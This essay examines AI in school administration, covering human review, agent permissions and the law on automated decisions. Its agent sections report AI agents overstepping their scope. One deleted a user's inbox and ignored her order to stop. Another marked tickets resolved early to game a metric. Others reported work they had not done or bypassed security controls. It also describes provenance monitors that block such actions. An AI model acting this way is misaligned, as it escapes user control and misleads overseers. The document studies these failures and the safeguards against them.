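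Another way to measure checking is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Suppose the office slips 20 false letters into a term's batches, each to the parents of a pupil who was away on a school trip. If the head stops only five, she is probably missing many real errors of the same kind. A colleague would have to remove the other 15 before they were sent. The test also helps to show whether a head seldom overrules the system because the software is good or because she has stopped reading the letters.

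This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. A school might measure how long staff spend on each approval and later use the figures in their appraisals. Staff who expect that may reject a few letters at random to look attentive.

Some measures work even when the reviewer is tired. The school can limit how many approvals one person handles in a day, rotate reviewers, and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. It can also choose reviewers who don't benefit from quick approval. For example, a deputy who asked for a staffing plan and has a deadline to meet is a poor choice to check it.

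Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a public agency should have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If no evidence showed that people could oversee the algorithm effectively, the agency could not rely on their oversight as a safeguard.

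Alder Road could do a small version of this. Before allowing an AI to rank staff, the governors could give the head an old staffing plan with ten mistakes in it and see how many she found. One head and one plan would prove little, so a group of schools or the vendor would need to run a proper trial. The governors might approve the results without questioning them, since they are busy and would be reading a confidently worded document. But they would make that judgement once, with time to ask questions, rather than every morning before lessons start.

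## Whether AI agents stay within the authority they are given

Even a careful head can check only what the system shows her, and an AI agent may also do something that nobody asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The software did not enforce this instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

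### Ordinary causes

An agent can exceed its authority without any hostile aim, often because the instruction is too vague. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. If the deputy at Alder Road asked the system to "sort out Thursday", she might want three lessons covered, but the system might rearrange the whole day. She can't spell everything out without doing most of the work herself.

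A goal that rewards finished work can have the same effect. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe a user who measured an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. If Alder Road judged its cover system by the number of unfilled lessons, the system might give one teacher four cover lessons in a week to keep that number at zero.

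Agents also often have access to more than they have permission to use. In Yan's experiment, a simulated assistant reads the user's bank transactions to help with the budget for a trip. It has access to the transactions and they are useful for the task, but the user never asked it to read them. Alder Road's system could do something similar if it worked through the deputy's account.

Finally, an agent may have permission for every step it takes but not for what the steps add up to.

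### Three permitted steps

Suppose Alder Road has given its system three permissions over two years, each for a good reason.

| Permission | Reason at the time | What the system does in March |
|---|---|---|
| Read absence records | To arrange cover | Counts each teacher's days off sick |
| Rank staff | To share cover lessons fairly | Lists teachers in order of days off |
| Email reports to the governors | To send monthly attendance figures | Sends the governors the list |

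No step breaks a rule, but the governors now have a list of staff ranked by sickness absence, which nobody at the school agreed to produce. If the system had asked the office to approve the email, a clerk would have seen a familiar recipient and a file called "staffing summary", and would have had little reason to refuse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cumulative authorisation failure" for cases where an allowed step completes a task that the user has forbidden. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the report.

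Their remedy is a monitor that records where each file came from. If L(z) is the set of sources behind a file z, and the agent makes z from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A new file inherits the origins of everything that went into it. The list at Alder Road would still carry the label "absence records" after the system had renamed it. Before the agent acts, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown".

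Hossain and colleagues also tested what people need to see when deciding whether to approve a request. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
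| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens may be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The unsafe cases also involved instructions that an attacker had planted, whereas nobody attacked Alder Road. An office would also seldom see a day when half the requests were unsafe.

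The monitor did better when it could block actions itself. One agent carried out unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and in 6 with it, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100. But the monitor needs a restriction to enforce. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's own rules, it caught only 30 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. Nobody at Alder Road had written down that the absence records were for cover only. The school would have to state which uses it allows, because a rule against sending anything made from the records would also block the cover notices.

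### What OpenAI expects of its models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec let a model act by itself only within a scope it shared with the user, an arrangement that closely resembles a written mandate. The scope had to cover which sub-tasks the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, such as money spent or data used, and when the model had to stop and ask. The model could not exceed the scope even if that seemed to be in the user's best interest. Each scope had a time limit, and any other agent the model brought in had to work under the same limits.

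Within its scope, the model was to prefer actions that were easy to reverse and caused little disruption, including to people who were not its users. For instance, if a user asked it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. If a user had trouble with a colleague, it could give advice but should never message the colleague on its own initiative.

Unlike users, third parties could not instruct the model, although it could consider their likely preferences when it interpreted an instruction. Suppose a teacher at Alder Road replies to a cover notice with "please stop using my absence records", and the system reads her email through a mail tool. Under these rules, her request has no authority unless the school has told the system to act on such replies. OpenAI also ruled out letting the model act as a whistleblower. A system that found signs of discrimination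 in the redundancy ranking could raise them with the deputy but could not write to the union. Few schools would want software that reported them on its own judgement, but this rule leaves the teacher relying on the deputy to act.

These rules describe what OpenAI wants, and the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow them. The rules can also conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling the effects of its actions, but a model that fills in too much has overstepped. The text has also changed since 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 update that mainly concerned teenagers, unsupported premises and the limits of what models can do. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a larger revision on 29 October changed the guidance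 on side effects and added guidance on oversight.

### Rules that users write for themselves

A school might prefer not to depend on the model's training and have people set rules in advance for software to enforce. Yan tested a version of this in August 2026 with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The script contained 11 actions that the user's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. There were three ways of giving permission:

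- In step-by-step approval, 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- In automated review, a model had already approved 8 actions and referred the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the 44 people in this group.
- In the policy group, 35 people first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

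The written policies blocked the least overreach, about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under step-by-step approval and 54 per cent under automated review. Yan assigned the early participants at random but put all the later recruits in the policy group. Among the 94 people assigned at random, policies blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval. Only 16 of them had written policies, so this estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 9.8 to 40.2 points. In the full sample the gap was 20.1 points.

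Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. Those rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to them during the day, and they approved 133. The "never" rules blocked 31 actions, and the "automatic" rules let 15 through. Even for private information, where every action in the script was overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask me first".

| Overreaching action | Approved, step by step | Approved when a policy said "ask" |
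|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The 40 per cent in the step-by-step column measures how often people said yes, not how often agents overstep, because Yan wrote the seven actions into the script. Without the call to the airport, the figure would be about 32 per cent. Saying yes was not always a mistake, since a user who is glad of the call has widened her own assistant's scope. At Alder Road, however, the deputy would be saying yes to the use of a colleague's records.

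The study does not show why the policy group approved more of the actions they saw, because they saw only those that their own rules had sent back to them, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. No real money or messages were at risk, and participants might have answered more firmly if the rules had been narrower, such as one for each recipient. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people are protected simply by writing the rules themselves. Participants in all three groups felt that they had a lot of control. If Alder Road's mandate required the agent to "ask the deputy" in every doubtful case, the agent's real limits would depend on her answers, including those she gave when busy.

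### What users complain about

Evidence about agents in use comes mainly from people who program with them. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts that described a delegation failure, meaning that an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. Cases where the agent was unable to do the task did not count. The posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups.

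| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or an agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports work that it did not do | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundaries | Acts outside the task, or without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Agrees with the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
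| Exposure of information | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a check but misses its purpose | 1.9% |

Agents overstepped their authority in about 14 per cent of all reports. The most common form was work outside the task, at 7.5 per cent, followed by important actions taken without asking, at 4.2 per cent. The 14 per cent excludes agents that asked too often, which are also in the autonomy boundaries group and make up 1.2 per cent of all reports.

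These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail at tasks. People whose agents behave well have little reason to post about it, and many of the 163,487 posts did not report on a particular job. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 regular users of agents about their experiences. Each judged written scenarios for five of the categories, so only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control and one of 14 had seen one expose information, while 15 of 17 had seen one give in to them against the evidence. How often people had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

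Participants in the survey expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, which is its most worrying result for a school. Across the 23 categories of failure, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61. Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included acting without asking and giving other agents too much power. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious than people who had not. One participant discarded an agent's out-of-scope changes and redid the work personally, but rated the failure only slightly serious and was willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues asked only the people who had delegated the work. Other people affected by a failure, such as a teacher whose sick days were disclosed to the school's governors, might rate it differently.

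### GPT-6.1 Astra

The problem also affects the most advanced models. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to Releasebot.

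A developer that holds back a product for this reason is taking scope seriously, and its tests found the fault before the public release. The decision is also evidence against assuming that more capable models automatically behave better. But a model can be called unreliable whether it oversteps once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand, so a school can learn little from the decision about what to expect from the software it already has.

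### Rare and falling?

Supporters of delegation can reply that offices are low-risk settings for agents, where such failures are rare and becoming rarer. There is some evidence of improvement, since ignored instructions and similar adherence failures fell from 31.4 to 20.7 per cent of the failures reported on Reddit over the 18 months. However, that share could have fallen because other complaints grew, and complaints about agents wasting time and resources did grow. Mittal and colleagues report no significant trend for overstepping. They suggest that people may be handing over larger tasks as agents get better at following instructions, which would also give agents more room to overstep.

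It is harder to say whether such failures are rare in offices. Yan's actions came from a script, and the Reddit posts were mostly about coding, so neither source gives a rate for office tasks. Even a low rate might matter. If Alder Road's system took 20 actions on each of 190 school days, or 3,800 a year, and overstepped once in every thousand, the school would have about four incidents a year. Four unnecessary cover notices would annoy a few teachers, but a single email listing everyone's sick days would do lasting damage. The school can reduce the damage more than it can reduce the rate, by keeping old absence records where the system cannot open them.

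The school could also estimate its own rate of overreach by comparing a random sample of logged actions with the mandate. If the deputy checked 100 actions and found no overreach, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, because a system that overstepped that often would pass the check about one time in twenty. That rate might be acceptable for a system that handles cover notices, but not for one that can open staff files.

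## Who can lawfully authorise an AI in a school or organisation

A deputy who checks the system's log against its mandate assumes that the mandate was valid. The directors of a private company can usually delegate authority largely as they choose, but the governors and head of a state school have only the powers that the law gives them. If the law does not let them delegate a power, they cannot give it to the system, even with a carefully written mandate and the consent of every teacher.

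### Powers that a body must use itself

In English public law, a body that receives a power from Parliament must use it itself unless the legislation, expressly or by implication, lets somebody else do so. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager had suspended London dockers without pay. The power to suspend them belonged to the local dock labour board, which had no right to delegate it to the manager, so the Court of Appeal declared the suspensions invalid. The board could not make them valid by ratifying the manager's decision, because it could not have authorised him beforehand. Ratification is therefore less useful to a public body than to a principal in ordinary agency law.

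Government departments have a wide exception, the Carltona principle. During the Second World War an official requisitioned a food factory under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works, and the owner objected that the commissioners had never considered the matter themselves. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal said that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. A responsible official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. The principle does not cover decisions that the law requires a particular minister to make personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s because a junior minister, rather than the Secretary of State, had considered the order detaining him.

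The Carltona principle assumes officials who are responsible to the minister and can explain themselves, and no English court has settled whether it covers a machine. When Parliament wanted computers to decide benefit claims, it passed section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which expressly lets a computer make such a decision as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Courts have extended the Carltona principle to some other office-holders, such as chief constables, but school governors have detailed delegation rules of their own, which leave little room for an implied exception.

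A body may still get help with a decision. In *Jeffs v New Zealand Dairy Production and Marketing Board* (1967), a board had to decide which dairies farmers would supply. It sent a committee to hear the farmers and then adopted the committee's recommendations, although the committee's report did not include what the farmers had said. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, quashed the decision but accepted that the board could have used a committee to collect the evidence and summarise it accurately. Governors who adopt a redundancy ranking without seeing the evidence behind it are in much the same position as the board, even though they are the right people to decide.

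### A tax letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the leading case on computer-generated letters, the Federal Court of Australia ruled on a letter that nobody had read before it went out.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to waive the interest. An officer with the authority to waive it typed a few details into a template. The system generated a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and describing that sum as including interest. Pintarich paid that amount on the last day. In May 2016 the tax office told him it would waive only a small part of the interest. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, he argued that the office had already used its power to waive the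 interest when it sent the letter, so the later decision was beyond its powers.

The officer said that he had never decided to waive anything and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The first judge found that there had been no decision, because nobody had considered the application. On appeal, all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the whole debt, but two still ruled against Pintarich. They reasoned that making a decision generally involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act, and that the tax office had done only the second.

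Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a person can make a decision without explicit thought, or make one that differs from what they intended. He also noted that nothing should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

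The majority's approach protects human decision-making but disadvantages the recipient. If one of Alder Road's January letters had promised a family that the school would take no further action over their son's attendance, the school could say that nobody had decided that. Air Canada was not allowed to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's promise in this way. The majority's reasoning might help a teacher in March, though. If neither the head nor the governors considered the ranking, she could argue that nobody with the power to dismiss her has yet decided to.

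Both arguments would be uncertain in England, because Australian judgments do not bind English courts. The case was also about an officer's mistake with a template, not a system that an agency had deliberately set up to make decisions. The tax office chose not to argue that it could remake a decision it had made by mistake, so the court did not rule on that.

### Governors, heads and staff in maintained schools

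A maintained school is funded through the local authority. *Maintained schools* (2025), the Department for Education's governance guide, makes the governing body accountable for strategic decisions and the head responsible for operational ones. The governing body can delegate to committees and in some cases to individuals, but it keeps overall legal responsibility for every decision. Under *The School Governance (Roles, Procedures and Allowances) (England) Regulations 2013*, the head is accountable to the governors for all her responsibilities and must follow any reasonable direction they give. The regulations also require governors to be open about their decisions, and the guide says they must be prepared to explain them.

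Building a timetable is normally operational, so the head can give the job to her deputy and can probably let the deputy use software. Buying a system that handles the records of 900 pupils looks more like a decision for the governors, who oversee the school's risks and money. None of this legislation mentions AI, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

The rules on dismissal are much more specific. *The School Staffing (England) Regulations 2009* let the governing body delegate the decision that somebody should stop working at the school to:

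- the head;
- one or more governors;
- one or more governors acting together with the head.

Only governors other than the head can take decisions about the head's own job. If the governors delegate a decision about another member of staff to a group that does not include the head, the head may attend and advise, and the group must consider that advice. The governing body cannot delegate its duty to establish procedures for discipline, grievances and poor performance. The 2009 list of people who can receive delegated powers does not include a deputy head acting alone or a computer system, and the regulations forbid any other delegation of staffing functions. A 2015 amendment added to the list, so a school should check the current text.

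So the governors at Alder Road cannot lawfully authorise the AI to choose who is made redundant, however precise the mandate. At least in this type of school, the law gives defenders of human decisions the reason they were looking for from outside the mandate. But it determines who holds formal authority much more than who holds real authority. The regulations do not prevent the head from using an AI when she prepares her advice, and if the governors have delegated the power to her, she can consult the ranking and make the decision herself.

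The type of school determines who carries out the dismissal. In foundation and voluntary-aided schools, the governing body is usually the employer (Holden, 2018, *Who is the employer*) and has the power to dismiss. In community schools, the local authority usually employs the staff, so the governors decide that someone should leave and notify the authority, which ends the contract.

Some other school powers are reserved for people in particular posts. Only the head, or someone acting as head, can suspend or exclude a pupil. Within a school, only the head, or a deputy or assistant head she has authorised, can issue a penalty notice (a fine for a child's absence). A system that sent these notices on its own would be doing something the head could not lawfully ask the school secretary to do.

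The law also limits what a school can ask of teachers, whether the request comes from a person or an AI system. The School Teachers' Pay and Conditions Document, which has legal force in maintained schools, allows schools to require cover from ordinary teachers only rarely and only when the need was unforeseeable. It also guarantees teachers planning time and forbids schools to use that time for cover. If the free period that a teacher lost in November was planning time, the notice was improper whether or not the governors had approved the system.

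*Staff Advice Handbook Update October 2021*, the government's staffing advice, urges governors to review delegated procedures regularly and make sure the right people are carrying them out. A governor who reviewed the delegated procedures at Alder Road in December would have found software doing a job the office used to do.

### Academies

Most English secondary schools are academies, which are run independently of the local authority by charitable companies called academy trusts. The 2009 staffing regulations do not apply to academies. For example, The Key's *The role of the governing board* explains that maintained schools' governing bodies must establish procedures for poor performance, whereas academy trusts can decide who has responsibility and delegate it. A trust's scheme of delegation records these choices and shows which decisions belong to the trustees, the central staff, the local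 governors and the head.

The head of an academy may therefore have more power over staffing than the head of a maintained school, or almost none. A trust with twenty schools might buy one AI system for all of them, and the heads would then be among the people affected. A trust could in theory include software in its scheme of delegation, but employment and data protection law would still apply to what the software did, and the trustees would still be accountable for it.

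Samira Sadeghi, director of trust governance at the Confederation of School Trusts, stresses this responsibility in *AI is not primarily a technology issue. It’s a governance issue* (2026). She finds it unhelpful for schools to wait for the government to tell them what to do.

### What the guidance adds

Many schools want more guidance on AI from the government. In September 2026 the House of Commons Education Committee took evidence on AI in education from witnesses including a teaching union official, researchers and exam boards (Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). Tes' *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026) reported that the committee heard school leaders were struggling to respond to the rapid growth of AI. Jordan (2026), in a Tes newsletter of the same title, describes prominent figures in education criticising the government's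 guidance so far. Two weeks later the committee's chair, Helen Hayes, told Tes that schools "urgently need" a framework. When the inquiry began, she had warned of the risks of using fast-changing technology without a clear framework for making decisions about it, as Computer Weekly's *MPs launch inquiry into use of tech in education* reported.

The union official's complaint fits the lack of clarity about AI decisions that leaders of academy trusts described in late 2025. However, she made it at a hearing, which is weaker evidence than a survey of schools, and she has her own reasons to ask for rules.

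There is some guidance already. The Chiltern Learning Trust and the Chartered College of Teaching first published a set of modules in June 2025, working closely with the Department for Education, and updated them in 2026. Schools Week reports that people have downloaded them more than 44,000 times. The new version covers business operations and administration. It allows schools to use AI to:

- explore patterns in attendance;
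- analyse staff costs and draft a budget;
- compare school policies with updated statutory guidance;
- summarise meetings, if everyone present knows about the recording and somebody checks the summary.

The guidance tells leaders to be "extremely cautious" with pupil data and not to outsource key decisions. AI can help structure a message or check that it is clear, but schools should not use it for messages that involve concern, reassurance or a sensitive context. A letter to the parents of a child who keeps missing school usually involves concern, so the January letters went against this advice. None of the changes Schools Week describes deals with ranking staff. The guidance clearly allows the deputy to ask for an analysis of staff costs in March, but the system's reply could turn that analysis into a proposal about particular people.

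A school does not break the law by ignoring these modules, but a parent or teacher could cite them in a dispute as evidence of what a careful school would have done.

### Automated decisions in data protection law

Data protection law applies to companies as well as schools. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

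The obvious way for an organisation to get around the rule is to have a person sign off on the AI's decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for information about her score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything, and neither would give the applicant an explanation.

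A court could apply the same reasoning to a vendor that ranks staff for a school, if the head relies heavily on the ranking. The comparison is imperfect because a vendor usually processes data on the school's instructions, whereas SCHUFA ran its own database. In a 2023 case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal directly examined the human involvement and found it little more than symbolic. Both courts considered how much the person contributed, which the experiments on deference also try to measure.

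A secret formula is also harder to defend in Europe than it was in Houston. In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a person can demand a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used to make an automated decision about them. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

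The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account, but it does not bind them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, which came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may take significant decisions in this way for a wider range of reasons than before. They must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, get human intervention and contest the result.

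Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. An organisation can base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. Alder Road's redundancy ranking used absence records, and days off sick are very probably health data. If the head only signed the list, the school would find it very hard to justify the decision. If she worked through the cases herself and changed her mind about some of them, the decision was not solely automated and these rules would not apply. The Act does not specify how much work is enough, but ministers can make regulations on this.

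A cover notice hardly has a "similarly significant" effect. A new timetable usually doesn't either, though it might if it forced a part-time teacher to give up a second job.

### Consent from employees

Data protection law does not generally require employers to get consent before using staff data, and consent from employees may not be valid. Consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, said in 2020 that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fear of consequences, so it considers consent an unsuitable legal basis for most data processing at work. The UK's regulator takes a similar view.

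A state school would normally rely on its public task or a legal obligation rather than consent, and it would need a further condition for health data. Even if every teacher clicked "accept", that would add little to the school's legal position.

The school still may not reuse records in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them, unless the law allows it. Using absence records collected to arrange cover to help decide who loses a job is therefore at least open to challenge, even if the head reviews every name. She could answer that employers have always considered attendance in redundancies, and she might succeed if the school's privacy notice had told staff that their absence records could be used this way.

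### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies most of its requirements to AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning, assess what level of education a person should receive or watch for cheating in exams. In employment, they include systems used for recruitment, promotion or dismissal decisions, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

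Ordinary timetabling is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, because software that matches teachers to classes by subject, contracted hours and free rooms does not allocate work according to anyone's behaviour or traits. The software could become high-risk if it gave difficult classes to teachers with the best results, or awkward cover lessons to those who seldom complain. A system that sorted pupils into sets by predicted ability might also be high-risk, because it could determine the level at which they are taught. The March ranking would be a clear case if Alder Road were in the EU. Systems that only do preparatory work for a decision are exempt unless they profile people, meaning that they automatically use people's data to evaluate things such as their performance or reliability.

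An organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it at work;
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

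Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it. Providers must design the system so that its overseers can override or stop it and stay aware of automation bias. In experiments, however, awareness alone has done little to reduce this bias.

The duty to inform workers gives them no right to refuse. The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for education and employment systems. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

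The Act generally does not apply to English schools. It may still affect them, because a vendor that also sells in Ireland or France has a reason to build the required logs and controls into the product it sells to everyone.

### Dismissal by machine in California and on platforms

California has gone further on dismissals with Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision, using the data behind the output or other evidence such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete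 or misleading, the employer cannot use it.

The employer must then tell the employee in a written notice that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a description of her own data that the system used. The law covers public employers, so it should reach state schools. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue, but the final one leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement.

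The corroboration rule requires more than a signature, because the reviewer must find support for the result. But a reviewer who starts from the machine's answer and looks for support is likely to find some. The statute also does not define "primarily", so an employer could avoid the notice by claiming that it relied on the system only moderately. The law is narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments and required notice before use in most cases. The law that passed therefore still allows a Californian school to let software arrange cover without telling anyone.

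The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, but applies to fewer employers. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as delivery and taxi services, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Workers can get an explanation and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

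An app that assigns supply teachers to schools in an EU country might count as a platform, though an ordinary school does not. A supply teacher who works through the app could therefore have a firmer right to a human decision than a permanent colleague at the same school.

### Redundancy law and three tasks in an English school

England has no equivalent of the Californian law. A teacher who loses her job at Alder Road would rely mainly on ordinary employment law, which was written for human managers but works reasonably well here. To dismiss fairly for redundancy, an employer should warn staff, consult them while it can still change its plans, choose reasonable criteria, apply them fairly and look for other work for them. In *John Brown Engineering v Brown* (1997), an employer refused to show employees their own selection scores, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the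 dismissals were unfair. A head who cannot explain how the software ranked a teacher would face a similar problem.

Marking a teacher down for absences that arose from a disability may also be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, unless the school can justify it. Marking her down for pregnancy-related sickness would be even harder to defend. The school would be liable whether the head or the software counted the days.

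The table below assumes that Alder Road is a maintained school.

| | Timetable and cover | Letters to parents | Redundancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise the AI | Law: the head, who runs daily operations and must follow the governors' reasonable directions. Unsettled: whether software may issue cover notices that nobody approves. | Law: the head, for ordinary letters. Guidance: do not use AI for messages of concern or reassurance. | Law: the governors, or those to whom they have properly delegated the decision, may use AI for advice but cannot delegate the decision to it. Unsettled: how heavily they may rely on the advice. |
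| Whom the school must tell or consult | Law: tell staff how it uses their data. Guidance: consider staff workload. | Law: tell parents how it uses family data; governors must have regard to parents' views. Unsettled: whether the duty to use data fairly requires a label saying that AI wrote the letter. | Law: consult each teacher at risk, and also the unions if it plans 20 or more redundancies within 90 days. |
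| What a person must decide | Law: nobody has to place each lesson by hand, but the school must respect the limits on cover and planning time. Unsettled: when a change is significant enough to trigger the rules on automated decisions. | Law: whether to issue a penalty notice or exclude a pupil. Guidance: what to write in a sensitive case. | Law: whether to dismiss, and whom. Unsettled: how much human involvement is "meaningful". |
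| How to challenge it | Law: the grievance procedure that governors must establish. Guidance: raise it with the head first. | Law: the school's complaints procedure; for misuse of data, a complaint to the school and then to the regulator. | Guidance: an appeal to governors who took no part in the decision. Law: an employment tribunal, for unfair dismissal or discrimination. |
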